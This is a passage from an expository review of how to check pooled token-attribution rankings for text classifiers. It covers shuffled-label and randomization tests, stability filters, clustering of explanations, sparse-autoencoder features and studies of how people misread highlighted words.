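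On the shuffled punctuation marks, comprehensiveness was at most 0.01 for every method, and sufficiency lay between −0.07 and 0.00. Plain gradients scored 0.00 on both, which did not distinguish them from the less biased methods. Their zero sufficiency only reflects a model that has learned nothing and predicts no better with 20 tokens than with one, although zero would normally be an excellent result. The setup also pushes both averages towards zero. Kamp and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct label, and the labels were random, so any deletion that moved the model towards one class raised that probability for about half the sequences and lowered it for the other half.

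They suggest using the two numbers to check the model instead. If both are near zero, the model has probably not found any cue for a token ranking to show.

### Punctuation in an accurate model's explanations

Real data contain cues, so Kamp and colleagues also trained both models to recognize sentences about causes, which often contain markers such as "because" or "depend on". Each input joined three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and the dataset included all six orders of every triple. The sentence with the strongest cue therefore came first, second and third equally often, so the top tokens from an unbiased method should be spread evenly across the three positions.

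Both models reached an F1 score (which is lowered by both misses and false alarms) above 0.98. BERT's top tokens came slightly too often from the last sentence, especially in non-causal inputs. ModernBERT's bias was only 0.01 to 0.03 on non-causal inputs, but on causal inputs it ranged from 0.01 with LIME to 0.11 with SHAP.

The top tokens themselves are more worrying for pooling. LIME's top tokens on BERT were mostly causal verbs such as "increases" and "produce". Integrated Gradients' top tokens on ModernBERT included some causal verbs, but also punctuation, determiners and topic words such as "climate" and "regime". High accuracy evidently does not guarantee a list free of such tokens. Some of these attributions could still be correct, because the texts covered only a few topics and a model might learn which topics tend to come with causal sentences.

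The methods picked more punctuation and function words in non-causal inputs, which have no causal marker. The same probably happens with other classes defined by an absence, such as harmless comments or non-spam messages. Punctuation at the top of a list for such a class is therefore weaker evidence of an artifact than it would be for the opposite class. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) similarly reports that when an abstract had no dominant clinical term, the scores spread over grammatical words and the explanations became unstable.

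### When methods disagree

In *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) compared methods by Jaccard similarity, the number of words two top-k sets share divided by the number of distinct words in the two sets combined. For one restaurant review, they list the ten words to which BERT gave the most attention (the weights it uses internally to combine tokens) and the ten that LIME scored highest for the same model. The two sets share only "enough", so their similarity is 1/19, or 0.05. The attention set also includes a full stop.

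Across three datasets, methods usually agreed more than chance, but agreement was low for the neural networks. Agreement was no more reliable for the single top word than for the top ten, and it tended to be lower for longer texts. The words chosen by LIME and SHAP generally had a mix of nouns, verbs and function words closer to that of the whole text than the words chosen by attention and other built-in scores. This pattern would appear if some of the picks were random, but also if the models really use ordinary words.

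Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that "which explanation is correct?" is usually the wrong question, because the methods make different assumptions, for instance about what it means for a word to be absent. Both methods should at least explain the same output and combine word pieces in the same way before anyone treats a disagreement as a sign of bias.

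Agreement between methods can also be misleading. In the study of medical abstracts, similarity was highest between methods that work alike. It was 0.31 for SHAP and LIME, which both hide words and measure how the output changes, and 0.30 for two methods that multiply gradients by another quantity. It was only 0.19 for SHAP and a method based on attention and gradients. SHAP and LIME may both rank a token highly because of an assumption they share, so comparing a gradient method with one that hides words is a better test.

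Pooling probably helps attribution methods agree on which tokens belong on the list more than on their order. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) pooled SHAP and LIME scores for 100 decisions by a credit-risk model. The two top-ten lists shared eight features, but LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. A credit table has far fewer features than a vocabulary has tokens, so two lists of tokens would probably share less.

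### Retraining the classifier

Models that make the same predictions can make them for different reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared different kinds of models, such as decision trees and linear models, on 20 datasets. Of the pairs that agreed on a prediction, 76.8% differed in at least one of their top three features. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained BERT and three related models twice on each of four datasets, changing only the random seed. They then compared the highest-scoring quarter of the tokens in texts where both copies made the same prediction. The average Jaccard similarity was between 0.56 and 0.68, depending on the attribution method, which is well above the 0.14 or so expected from two random quarters but well below the 1 that full agreement would give.

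Attributions can be more stable for units larger than tokens. When *More Than Words* (2021) scored whole sentences, two such copies had exactly the same top quarter of sentences in 53% of cases in one comparison, although tokens were more stable for some models and datasets. Developers can also train a model to give more stable explanations. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023), this raised the overlap between one model and three retrained copies from about 0.34 to between 0.44 and 0.56.

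A pooled ranking can instead use the instability to filter out words. Rönnqvist and colleagues did this with their 100 retrained web-page classifiers, each of which also started with new random values in its final layer. In every run, they selected the 20 highest-scoring words on each page. A word entered the list for a class only if it was selected in more than 60% of the runs and occurred in more than five documents. They ranked the remaining words by average score.

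Their follow-up, *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions* (2022), shows how much the filter removes. Before filtering, the ten highest-scoring words for informational pages included "lollies", "verdant", "gerald" and "exaggerating", and each of the ten was selected in only one to three of the 100 runs. The highest-scoring word to pass the new 70% threshold was "abstract", which ranked 45th before filtering and was selected in 98% of runs. To collect 100 stable words for a class, the researchers had to go down to rank 22,940 on average. Much of this is due to a familiar weakness of ranking by averages, which puts rare words first, but a user who trained only one model could not have known that "abstract" was more stable than "lollies".

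The filter also has drawbacks. Each run explains only a third of the pages, so a word that occurs in two pages of a class has a chance of being selected in only about 55% of runs. It fails the threshold even if the model relies on it every time. The follow-up also drops any token without a letter, such as "8" or "/". That rule would exclude "1867", which was selected in 92% of runs in the 2021 list for narrative pages and is the sort of odd token that someone looking for artifacts would want to investigate.

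The top word for the Opinion class in 2021 was "psalms", which was selected in 94% of runs and had the highest score of any listed word in any class. "Psalm" came fourth and was selected in every run, and the follow-up's list contains "psalm", "bible", "eucharistic" and "testament". Opinion writing in general has little to do with psalms. The most likely explanation is that the Opinion pages in this corpus included many sermons and religious blogs, although the researchers don't discuss the word. Four weekdays on the follow-up's list could similarly come from the date stamps on blog posts.

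Retraining on 100 splits removes words that rank highly only because of one seed or one split. It cannot expose a word that reflects how the corpus was collected, because all the splits come from the same collection of pages and the word will be perfectly stable across them. A stability filter is therefore useful for finding artifacts but cannot rule them out. It also doesn't remove a consistent bias in the attribution method. If Integrated Gradients favours some token in every model, that token can pass with 100%.

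### Randomization tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for attribution methods. The parameter test replaces the model's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the explanations before and after. The data test trains a new model on shuffled training labels until it has memorized more than 95% of them, then compares its explanations with the original model's. A method whose scores barely change cannot be explaining what the original model learned.

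The tests used image classifiers. Plain gradients passed because they changed when the weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same picture regardless of the weights. Its output resembled that of an edge detector, which needs no model. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of their scores became unrelated to the originals almost immediately, but the magnitudes kept the outline of the object because both methods multiply by the input. If one pixel has a value of 5 and another 0.1, the first will usually get the product with the larger magnitude even when the gradients are random.

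The result for text depends on how the scores are combined. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, randomized a BERT sentiment classifier and found that the similarity between old and new Integrated Gradients scores dropped to around zero, even with the multiplication. They added up the values in each token's embedding with their signs, so much of the input's structure cancelled out. Zafar and colleagues used the L2 norm, which has no sign, and got a much less reassuring result:

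| Method | Similarity of two trained models | Similarity of a trained model and one with random top layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

Only SHAP clearly distinguished a second trained model from one that could not do the task. The gradient row is for Grad-L2, which found nearly all the planted cues on BERT. This is a hard test, however, because the model that could not do the task kept the whole encoder of the model it was compared with, and only the layers above the encoder were random. If the encoder had already learned to amplify certain tokens, a faithful method might highlight them in both models.

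The signed result may also look better than it is. Random top layers can swap the two classes, which reverses every sign but leaves the important tokens the same. If the similarities are strongly positive in half the trials and strongly negative in the other half, they can average zero.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) makes the point about encoders more generally. If the lower layers ignore a feature, randomizing the upper layers cannot make it relevant, so a faithful explanation should keep some of its structure. Binder, Weber and colleagues also prove that pure noise gets nearly the best possible result on the usual similarity measure, since its scores before and after randomization are unrelated. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation did badly on the randomization test but clearly beat plain gradients when they hid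 parts of the image and measured how the prediction changed. They conclude that the randomization test should not be used to rank methods.

The choice of task also matters. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) observe that an image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it, and both can be reasonable. They built images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object for the trained model and gave a visibly different map for the random one. They accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but doubt that this requirement is strict enough to separate good methods from bad ones.

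### Comparing the list with one from shuffled labels

A pooled ranking needs a narrower test than a verdict on the method: whether each listed token owes its place to the labels. Shuffling the labels suits this well, because the texts, token frequencies, usual positions and pretrained encoder all stay the same. The whole check takes three steps:

1. Train the classifier about ten times with new seeds and, if possible, new splits. Pool the scores each time and record how often each token makes the top 50.
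2. Repeat the pooling with an attribution method that works differently.
3. Shuffle the training labels, retrain with the same settings, and pool the scores for the same held-out texts. Do this about ten times with a new shuffle each time, since a single shuffle can leave a token correlated with a label by chance.

For a classifier of film reviews, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

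| Token | Average score, real labels | Average score, shuffled labels | Runs in top 50 | Runs in top 50, other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| . | 0.28 | 0.27 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| zither | 0.35 | 0.04 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The rating token "8" passes every check, so it is worth testing with an experiment on the model. "Zither" has the highest average score, but that score depends on the seed. The full stop would pass any stability filter, but it scores just as high when there is nothing to learn, so its rank is little evidence of what the real classifier uses. The classifier may still rely on full stops, but finding out requires editing the texts and checking whether the predictions change.

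A model trained on shuffled labels may give almost the same output for every text, which makes its raw scores tiny and every token in the real model's list look genuine by comparison. Normalized scores or ranks avoid this. The shuffled-label model may also predict the same class for every text, so it is better to explain the same class for the same texts in both models. Memorization is a drawback here, although Adebayo and colleagues wanted it, because a model that has memorized its texts may rely on rare words that identify them. Its list would then reflect that reliance as well as the bias of the method.

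Shuffled labels show which tokens the method promotes without cause, and planted cues show which ones it misses. If retraining on the full dataset takes too much compute, sequences like those of Kamp and colleagues are a rough substitute. Fine-tuning on them took two to three minutes per model on one consumer graphics card, and anyone can build similar ones from the tokens that look suspicious in a particular list.

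## Patterns that a word list cannot show

A pooled ranking can pass all of these checks and still give a misleading picture of the model, because it has only one score for each token. Imagine two spam filters that give most emails a 10% probability of being spam. The pair filter raises this to 90% if an email contains both "invoice" and "attached", and ignores either word on its own. The single-word filter adds two percentage points for each of these words, whatever else the email contains. Suppose that each word occurs in 1,000 emails and that 50 emails contain both. SHAP splits the pair filter's rise of 0.80 equally between the two words, so "invoice" gets these scores (and so does "attached"):

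| Score of "invoice" | Pair filter | Single-word filter |
|---|---|---|
| In each of the 50 emails with both words | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| In each of the other 950 emails | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Sum | 20 | 20 |
| Average | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The pooled scores are identical, but only the pair filter would send 50 emails to the spam folder because of these words. A word like "winner" that always added 0.20 would have ten times their average and rank far above them. Even someone who noticed "invoice" and inserted it into other emails would rarely see the pair filter's output change, because most of those emails lack "attached".

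Pooling discards word order too. In one of the rules that Bastings and colleagues planted, the order of two tokens determined the label. Both tokens matter in both classes, so a faithful method would put them at the top of each class's list.

A token can also mean different things in different texts. "Unpredictable" is praise for a thriller's plot and a complaint about a car's steering, so its pooled score in a dataset with both kinds of review describes neither use.

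### Scoring combinations of tokens

*SPEX* (2025) describes a text in which "never" and "fails" work together. Methods that score tokens one by one miss this interaction and give both words positive scores, so pooling could put "fails" on a list of positive words. Interaction methods also score combinations, but a 200-token review has 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million triples. *SPEX* handles long texts by assuming that a few interactions drive most outputs.

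*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) adds scores for pairs of tokens to existing methods such as AttnLRP. For one prompt to the language model Gemma 3, the ordinary scores were highest for "recipe", "vegan" and "butter", while the pair scores highlighted "honey" with "butter" and "is" with "vegan". Pooling pair scores over a dataset would make the rare-word problem far worse, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has about 450 million possible pairs, most of which occur rarely or never.

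In *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (2023), Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues extract whole patterns instead. They mask a text's tokens one at a time, starting with the lowest Integrated Gradients score, until the prediction flips. The tokens still visible just before the flip form a pattern, such as "don't" and "like" for a negative review. If the prediction never flips, the program returns the last remaining token, which may not be a real pattern.

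They applied this to 1,000 examples from MNLI and a RoBERTa model (a relative of BERT) trained on that dataset. One pattern was "is" and "always" in the hypothesis, which pointed to the neutral class. When the model predicted neutral for an MNLI example with this pair, it was right 97% of the time. On ANLI, a deliberately harder inference dataset, it predicted neutral for 61% of the examples with the pair, and its F1 score on them was five points below its score on the whole dataset. This is a fairly mild shortcut, and "always" may account for most of the effect because "is" occurs in so many sentences. A comparison with "always" alone would settle this.

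### Clustering the explanations

Ebert and colleagues keep each text's explanation together and look for groups of similar ones:

1. Give each text a vector with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry holds the token's largest score in that text, or zero if the token is absent.
2. Keep the five largest entries and set the rest to zero.
3. Normalize the vector to length 1.
4. Group the vectors with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters, or look up the nearest neighbours of a single text.

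The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 minus twice their dot product, so texts are close together when they share their high-scoring tokens. If no other word matters to the pair filter, its explanation for each of the 50 emails with both words has entries of 0.71 for "invoice" and "attached". All 50 vectors are then identical, and the top terms of their cluster are those two words.

To test the method, Ebert and colleagues planted a two-token rule in SST2, following the procedure of Bastings and colleagues. When a token called COMMON appeared with either CLASS_0 or CLASS_1, the pair determined the label, and BERT learned this rule perfectly. Of the test texts that BERT assigned to class 0, 227 contained a planted pair, and the researchers checked whether k-means with three clusters would put these texts in their own cluster.

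They repeated the test, with five clusters, on their sample of 2,500 IMDB reviews, 245 of which contain ratings. For each kind of vector, the table describes the cluster with the highest precision. Precision is the share of the cluster's texts that contain the cue, and recall is the share of all texts with the cue that are in the cluster.

| What the vector contains | Planted rule: precision | Planted rule: recall | IMDB: precision | IMDB: recall |
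|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-L2 scores | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients scores | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Each word's PMI with the predicted class | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| BERT's final representation of the CLS marker | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

The planted rule was an easy test, since BERT's own representation of the text was also enough to find it without any attribution scores. IMDB separates the methods better. About 10% of the sampled reviews contain a rating, so a precision of 0.12 or 0.13 is barely better than picking reviews at random. Only the Grad-L2 vectors produced a useful cluster, although with 20 clusters, BERT's representation did produce one with a precision of 0.94. That cluster captured only 21% of the reviews with ratings, compared with 47% for Grad-L2.

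Choosing the cluster with the highest precision requires knowing which reviews contain ratings. A developer who does not know this would have to spot the cluster from its top terms. That would have been easy here, because those terms were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2", while the other clusters had terms like "terrible", "awful" and "boring".

Ebert and colleagues also found a pattern in the vectors that nobody had planted. They mapped 10,000 Wikipedia comments with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a two-dimensional plot. One dense cluster of harmless comments consisted entirely of automatically generated text, "redirect talk:" followed by a page title. Such comments make up over 1% of the test set and nearly 1% of the training set. A model learns little about toxic language from them, and they make the test slightly easier.

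PMI did not link "redirect" or "talk" to the harmless class. This may be partly because about 90% of the comments are harmless, so even a word that never occurs in a toxic comment can have a PMI of only log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15.

Clustering can also separate the uses of a single word, which a pooled ranking would combine into one entry. The classifier often treated "gay" as a sign of toxicity, and gave "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people" a probability of 0.85 of being toxic. Among the 487 test comments containing the word, the map showed groups of harmless comments in which "homosexual", "sexuality" or "LGBT" also scored highly. Ebert and colleagues conclude that anyone adding harmless examples of the word to the training data should choose other contexts, because the model already handles these. On simulated data, *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP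 analysis* (2026) likewise found that clusters of SHAP vectors recovered two subgroups within one class.

### When averaging merges different mechanisms

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) study the same problem in circuits, which are small sets of connections inside a language model that reproduce its behaviour on a task. Researchers usually find a circuit by scoring every connection on each example, averaging the scores over a dataset and keeping the highest-scoring connections.

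Rai and colleagues mixed equal parts of two unrelated tasks, adding numbers and recalling which object was in which box. They measured how much of Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour each circuit reproduced, on a scale where 1 means all of it and 0 means no more than an empty circuit.

| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
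| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture did well on both tasks, although it was largely two circuits added together. A pooled token list could similarly do well on a deletion test even if it merged two different strategies.

Their remedy is to cluster the examples by their scores before averaging. This cleanly separated unrelated tasks, and mostly separated variants of the same task when each variant's circuit failed on the other. But when the differences were subtler, the clusters were not consistently more structured than random groups. Random groups showed an apparent boundary even in two of the seven clearest cases. Anyone who clusters explanations should therefore run the same analysis on randomly grouped texts.

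Someone still has to work out what the members of a cluster have in common. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, automated a similar step for sound. They extracted the parts of each recording that mattered most to a classifier, had six audio-language models describe them, and had another language model summarize the descriptions for each class. They kept a concept only if at least three of the six models supported it.

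Four of the classifiers had learned to rely on a background sound. Three of these sounds, including laughter in recordings of applause, appeared by name in the summaries. The fourth, wind in recordings of birds, appeared as "continuous sound". The same approach could work for text by summarizing highlighted phrases instead of single tokens, but it would depend on the language model detecting the pattern.

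### Order, length, position and the form of a question

The vectors of Ebert and colleagues still don't record word order, text length, the position of each token or which part of the input it came from. In natural language inference, a model might rely on "not" in the hypothesis without using the premise, but the vector has the same entry for "not" whichever sentence it comes from.

Giving the premise and the hypothesis separate entries would fix this, but each entry would be based on fewer texts. Haraguchi and colleagues kept the two sentences separate in their patterns, and most of the inference shortcuts they found were in the hypothesis. Separate entries for the first and last sentences of a review could help with position in the same way. Length and word overlap are harder because no particular token represents them.

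Pezeshkpour and colleagues found another abstract pattern in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. Questions that BERT answered wrongly often had the same form as the training examples that most influenced those answers. For "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the most influential example was "Is that basil the same as sweet basil?" Their bag-of-words method often picked out the word "same", but a reader who sees only that word has to guess the rest of the form.

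They then rewrote every test question of the form "Is X the same as Y?" in two ways. Changing it to "Is X and Y the same?" preserves the meaning, so no predictions should have flipped, but 10% did. Changing it to "Is X different from Y?" reverses the meaning, so all predictions should have flipped, but only 23% did.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues doubted that this met their definition of an artifact, because the answers to questions of this form are not skewed towards "yes" or "no" in the dataset. The model clearly has a fault, but the dataset may not contain an artifact, and a statistic measuring correlations between words and labels would give no reason to flag "same".

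It is also unclear whether the model relies on the form of the question. It might answer mostly from the passage and make little use of "same" and "different". That would explain why reversing the question changed so few answers. If the model depended on the exact wording, the harmless paraphrase should probably have changed more answers than it did.

### Rules and learned features in place of tokens

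A ranking can include length and overlap if each entry is a rule. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has a language model read unlabelled training texts and propose patterns as short pieces of code that return true or false. *UNMASK* then runs each rule on the training data and keeps it only if its correlation with a label also appears in a separate part of the data. Finally, it edits texts to remove the pattern and checks whether the classifier's predictions change.

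Ten rules passed the statistical tests on MNLI, including three versions of word overlap and one about the length of the hypothesis. The edits indicated that BERT relied on nine of the ten and RoBERTa on six. One rule, which combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, correlated very strongly with contradiction, but neither model relied on it.

The program also did better than single-word statistics on online comments labelled for toxicity. The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults. Six of the program's ten rules included identity terms, and together they covered six of the eight groups that human annotators marked, such as religious groups.

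The results on MNLI may overstate how well the method works. Researchers have written about word overlap and negation in this dataset for years, so the language model may already have learned about these patterns in training. Ravuru and Srivastava also acknowledge that a true-or-false rule cannot capture shortcuts based on topic or style.

Sparse autoencoders can find some of these vaguer patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal representation of each token as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) trained one on a BERT classifier of news articles, with 6,144 features, only eight of which are active for each token. One feature responds to sports statistics, so it groups many numbers and names that a token list would show separately.

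Their tool ranks features by the texts that activate them, for instance by how often the model labels those texts "business" when they are about science and technology. The rankings show only correlation, since a feature can be active in misclassified texts without causing the errors. Five PhD students who tried the tool found the rankings helpful but wanted to see whole articles, because they could not always tell from short excerpts whether the model or the label was wrong. Some also doubted the quality of the features, partly because they could not reproduce a feature's behaviour with their own test sentences.

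Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, used such features to study detectors of AI-written text. They had a language model describe each feature and discarded those whose descriptions poorly predicted how strongly different texts would activate them. On a dataset of academic peer reviews, one feature responded to double colons after bold section headings. It was active in 11 reviews written by people and over 54,000 written by GPT-4o. A token list could have shown the double colons but not that they followed bold headings.

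The descriptions can still miss context. If a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", and "Tom" appears nowhere else in the data, the description will probably mention only "Tom" and still pass the check. In an informal test of some of the features, Dugan and colleagues found that about half of the descriptions were too broad to some degree. Their explanations describe a new linear classifier built on the features, which may not behave exactly like the original detector. The explanations also lose the order of the features and how often each one appears, because they keep only each feature's highest activation in a text.

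In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use features from one language model to describe another model's training data. Finding out what the other model learned from that data takes a separate test. In 10,000 training examples for the chatbot Tulu-3, they found that features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts occurred together with a feature for "hope" in the answers. The cause was the sentence "I hope it is correct", which the dataset's makers had told another model to include when it generated solutions to mathematics problems.

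Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu-3 had learned the pattern. It used the sentence mainly when a problem had several parts and a named character, and sometimes even for coding questions. A language model asked to look for odd correlations in the same data had missed this one.

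## How people misread highlighted words and word lists

An accurate ranking can still mislead the person who reads it. Four mistakes seem especially likely with pooled rankings, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Reading error | Evidence from human readers |
|---|---|
| Taking a plausible list as proof of a sound model | Measured with word clouds; weaker evidence from images |
| Taking an implausible list as proof of a broken method | Argued; one experiment measured a related effect |
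| Inventing a story for a token after seeing it | Observed in one small study of tabular data; otherwise argued |
| Reading a rank as an effect size | Argued; experiments measured a related effect |

Most of the experiments used highlighted texts or images, so applying their results to ranked lists takes some guesswork. There are also few such experiments. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), researchers mostly score explanations with computational metrics, and the existing user studies give mixed evidence on whether explanations help.

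### Importance shown and importance perceived

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people perceive the importance that a display shows. They gave 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews. Each word had an importance score, and higher scores had a stronger red background. The workers rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to a model that judged sentiment. The researchers had assigned the scores at random, so only the colour carried information about importance.

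Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But among words of the same colour, ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters, then fell. Ratings were also higher in short sentences, for strongly positive or negative words, and later in the experiment.

Longer words have a larger coloured area, which probably explains most of the length effect. The sentiment effect suggests that people partly answered a different question, namely which words they would have used themselves. One participant gave a highlighted full stop only a 3 because they were "uncertain why the period at the end of the sentence would be important".

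Two more studies tried another language and real attribution scores:

| Study | People | Ratings | What changed the ratings besides the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English sentiment, random scores | 50 | 7,500 | Word length, sentence length, sentiment, time in the experiment, rank in the sentence |
| German fact checking, random scores | 25 | 3,750 | Word length, sentence length, time in the experiment, position, capitals, grammatical role |
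| English sentiment, Integrated Gradients | 60 | 3,000 | Word length, word frequency, rank in the sentence |

Word length is the only one of these properties that mattered in all three. It makes single-character tokens such as "8", "/" and "." easier to overlook, and these are the tokens that someone looking for artifacts most needs to notice.

The 60 people in the last study also rated words under two altered displays. Adjusting the colours to cancel the predicted biases removed the drift over time but left a different length bias. Replacing the colours with bars of equal width removed the length effect, which is a good reason to show a pooled ranking as a bar chart. In a word cloud, "disappointment" covers far more area than "8" at the same font size.

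*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment with 100 crowdworkers and 150 Wikipedia sentences. The length effect appeared again, and a word's perceived importance also depended on the colour of the words next to it. With random scores, a strongly coloured "New" made a moderately coloured "York" seem more important, because the two words form a phrase. A strongly coloured neighbour outside the phrase made a word seem less important. With SHAP scores, the pattern within phrases changed, and the word on the right had more influence. Neighbours therefore affect ratings, but it is hard to predict whether they will raise or lower them. Jacovi and colleagues present the result as proof that such effects exist and don't expect the details to hold everywhere.

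None of these studies tested how a token's neighbours in a ranked list affect the way people interpret it. A reader might well recognize "/" as part of a rating if it appears between "8" and "10", but dismiss it as noise between "awful" and "the".

### Ranks and effect sizes

In both of their English studies, Schuff and colleagues found that a word's rank in its sentence affected its rating even after they accounted for its colour. Participants' comments fit this finding. One person gave a pale word a low rating because other words in the sentence were a deeper red. People seem to judge a word's importance by comparing it with the other words in the sentence, so some word will always seem the most important.

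A pooled ranking has a top token even when no token matters much. Suppose "8" ranks first for two classifiers, but deleting it lowers the predicted probability by an average of 0.20 in one and 0.002 in the other. The two rankings could be identical, and normalized scores won't show the difference either. A bar chart makes the difference even harder to see if the software stretches the longest bar to fill the chart.

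These studies did not measure how much readers of a ranking think the top token affects predictions, so the error is still an inference. It would be easy to prevent by printing, next to each token, the average change in the prediction when that token is deleted.

### Finding a cue in the explanations

Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested whether explanations help people find an artifact. They planted one of three kinds of cue in the IMDB training reviews:

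- one of six neutral adjectives, inserted into positive reviews
- one of six common first names, which replaced the names in positive reviews
- male pronouns in positive reviews and female pronouns in negative ones, with "they", "them" and "their" replacing the rest

In the test reviews, the cue no longer predicted the label, so a classifier that relied on it made mistakes. Nine graduate students with experience of similar models each did three tasks, with a different kind of cue and explanation each time. In each task they saw ten misclassified reviews and had to name the cue and the label it went with. They could also type in their own texts and see what the classifier predicted.

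| Explanation | Cues identified | Model queries | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training examples | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated Gradients scores for the test review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Training-feature attribution | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Students who saw whole training examples mostly gave up early. With nine students, the difference between 31.6% and 47.0% could easily be due to chance. Extra queries may also explain part of the difference, since the students with training-feature attribution ran more experiments of their own.

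The low success rates are more informative than the ranking of the methods. The participants were specialists who knew that there was a cue and that it consisted of particular words, and the cue practically determined the training label. They still failed more than half the time with the best explanations. Someone auditing a real classifier has none of these advantages, although a pooled list would combine evidence from more than ten reviews.

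Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, looked at what happens when nobody mentions a cue. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use. Some people judged a sound model and others a flawed one that relied on a planted visual cue. The researchers warned one group that such cues might exist and told the other group nothing. Ratings ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and these are the medians:

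| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Pixel attributions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how much a class depends on a concept, such as a text tag, that the user defines with example images. Only people who had both these scores and a warning tended to reject the flawed model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations work for a cue the user doesn't already suspect.

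The median ratings are slightly more favorable to pixel attributions. People who saw these attributions rated the flawed model one point below the sound one, with or without a warning. But one point may not mean much, because people who had a warning and saw only predictions rated the flawed model one point above the sound one.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. Its subtitle says some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown cues. But it proposes a way to score explanation methods, and people may miss a difference that a program can detect. Neither paper settles how well people would do with a list of tokens. A list could be easier than an image because it names the cue, or harder because "8" looks less out of place in a review than a hospital tag does on an X-ray.

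### Judging word clouds

A debugging experiment in *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) comes closest to testing pooled lists. The researchers trained convolutional networks with 30 hidden features each, where a feature is a number that the network computes from the text and uses to choose a class. For every feature, they made a word cloud of the training phrases that activated it most. Ten crowdworkers said which class, if any, each cloud fitted. The researchers used the answers to decide which features to switch off.

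Readers were good at judging relevance. On restaurant reviews, switching off the ten features whose word clouds they rated highest hurt the classifier more than switching off the middle ten, and switching off the lowest-rated ten slightly improved it. On product categories, however, even the lowest-rated ten were slightly useful.

The results were also good for the newsgroup messages about atheism and Christianity from the introduction. Many of the prominent words for atheism were people's names, such as "Keith" and "Schneider". Based on the workers' answers, the researchers switched off about 14 of the 30 features. The F1 score on newsgroup messages fell from 0.853 to 0.828, but on web pages about the same subjects it rose from 0.731 to 0.799. The workers recognized that names have no bearing on the topic, and removing them helped on the web pages, where the names no longer worked as cues.

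The workers had more trouble with word clouds that mixed good and bad evidence. One task was to tell surgeons' biographies from nurses', and the workers were told not to treat gendered words as evidence for either occupation. Switching off the features they rejected reduced the gender gap in false positives from 0.250 to 0.163. But they kept features with phrases like "his surgical expertise", which combine a valid cue with a gendered word. When a single annotator rejected every cloud with prominent gendered words, the gap shrank further.

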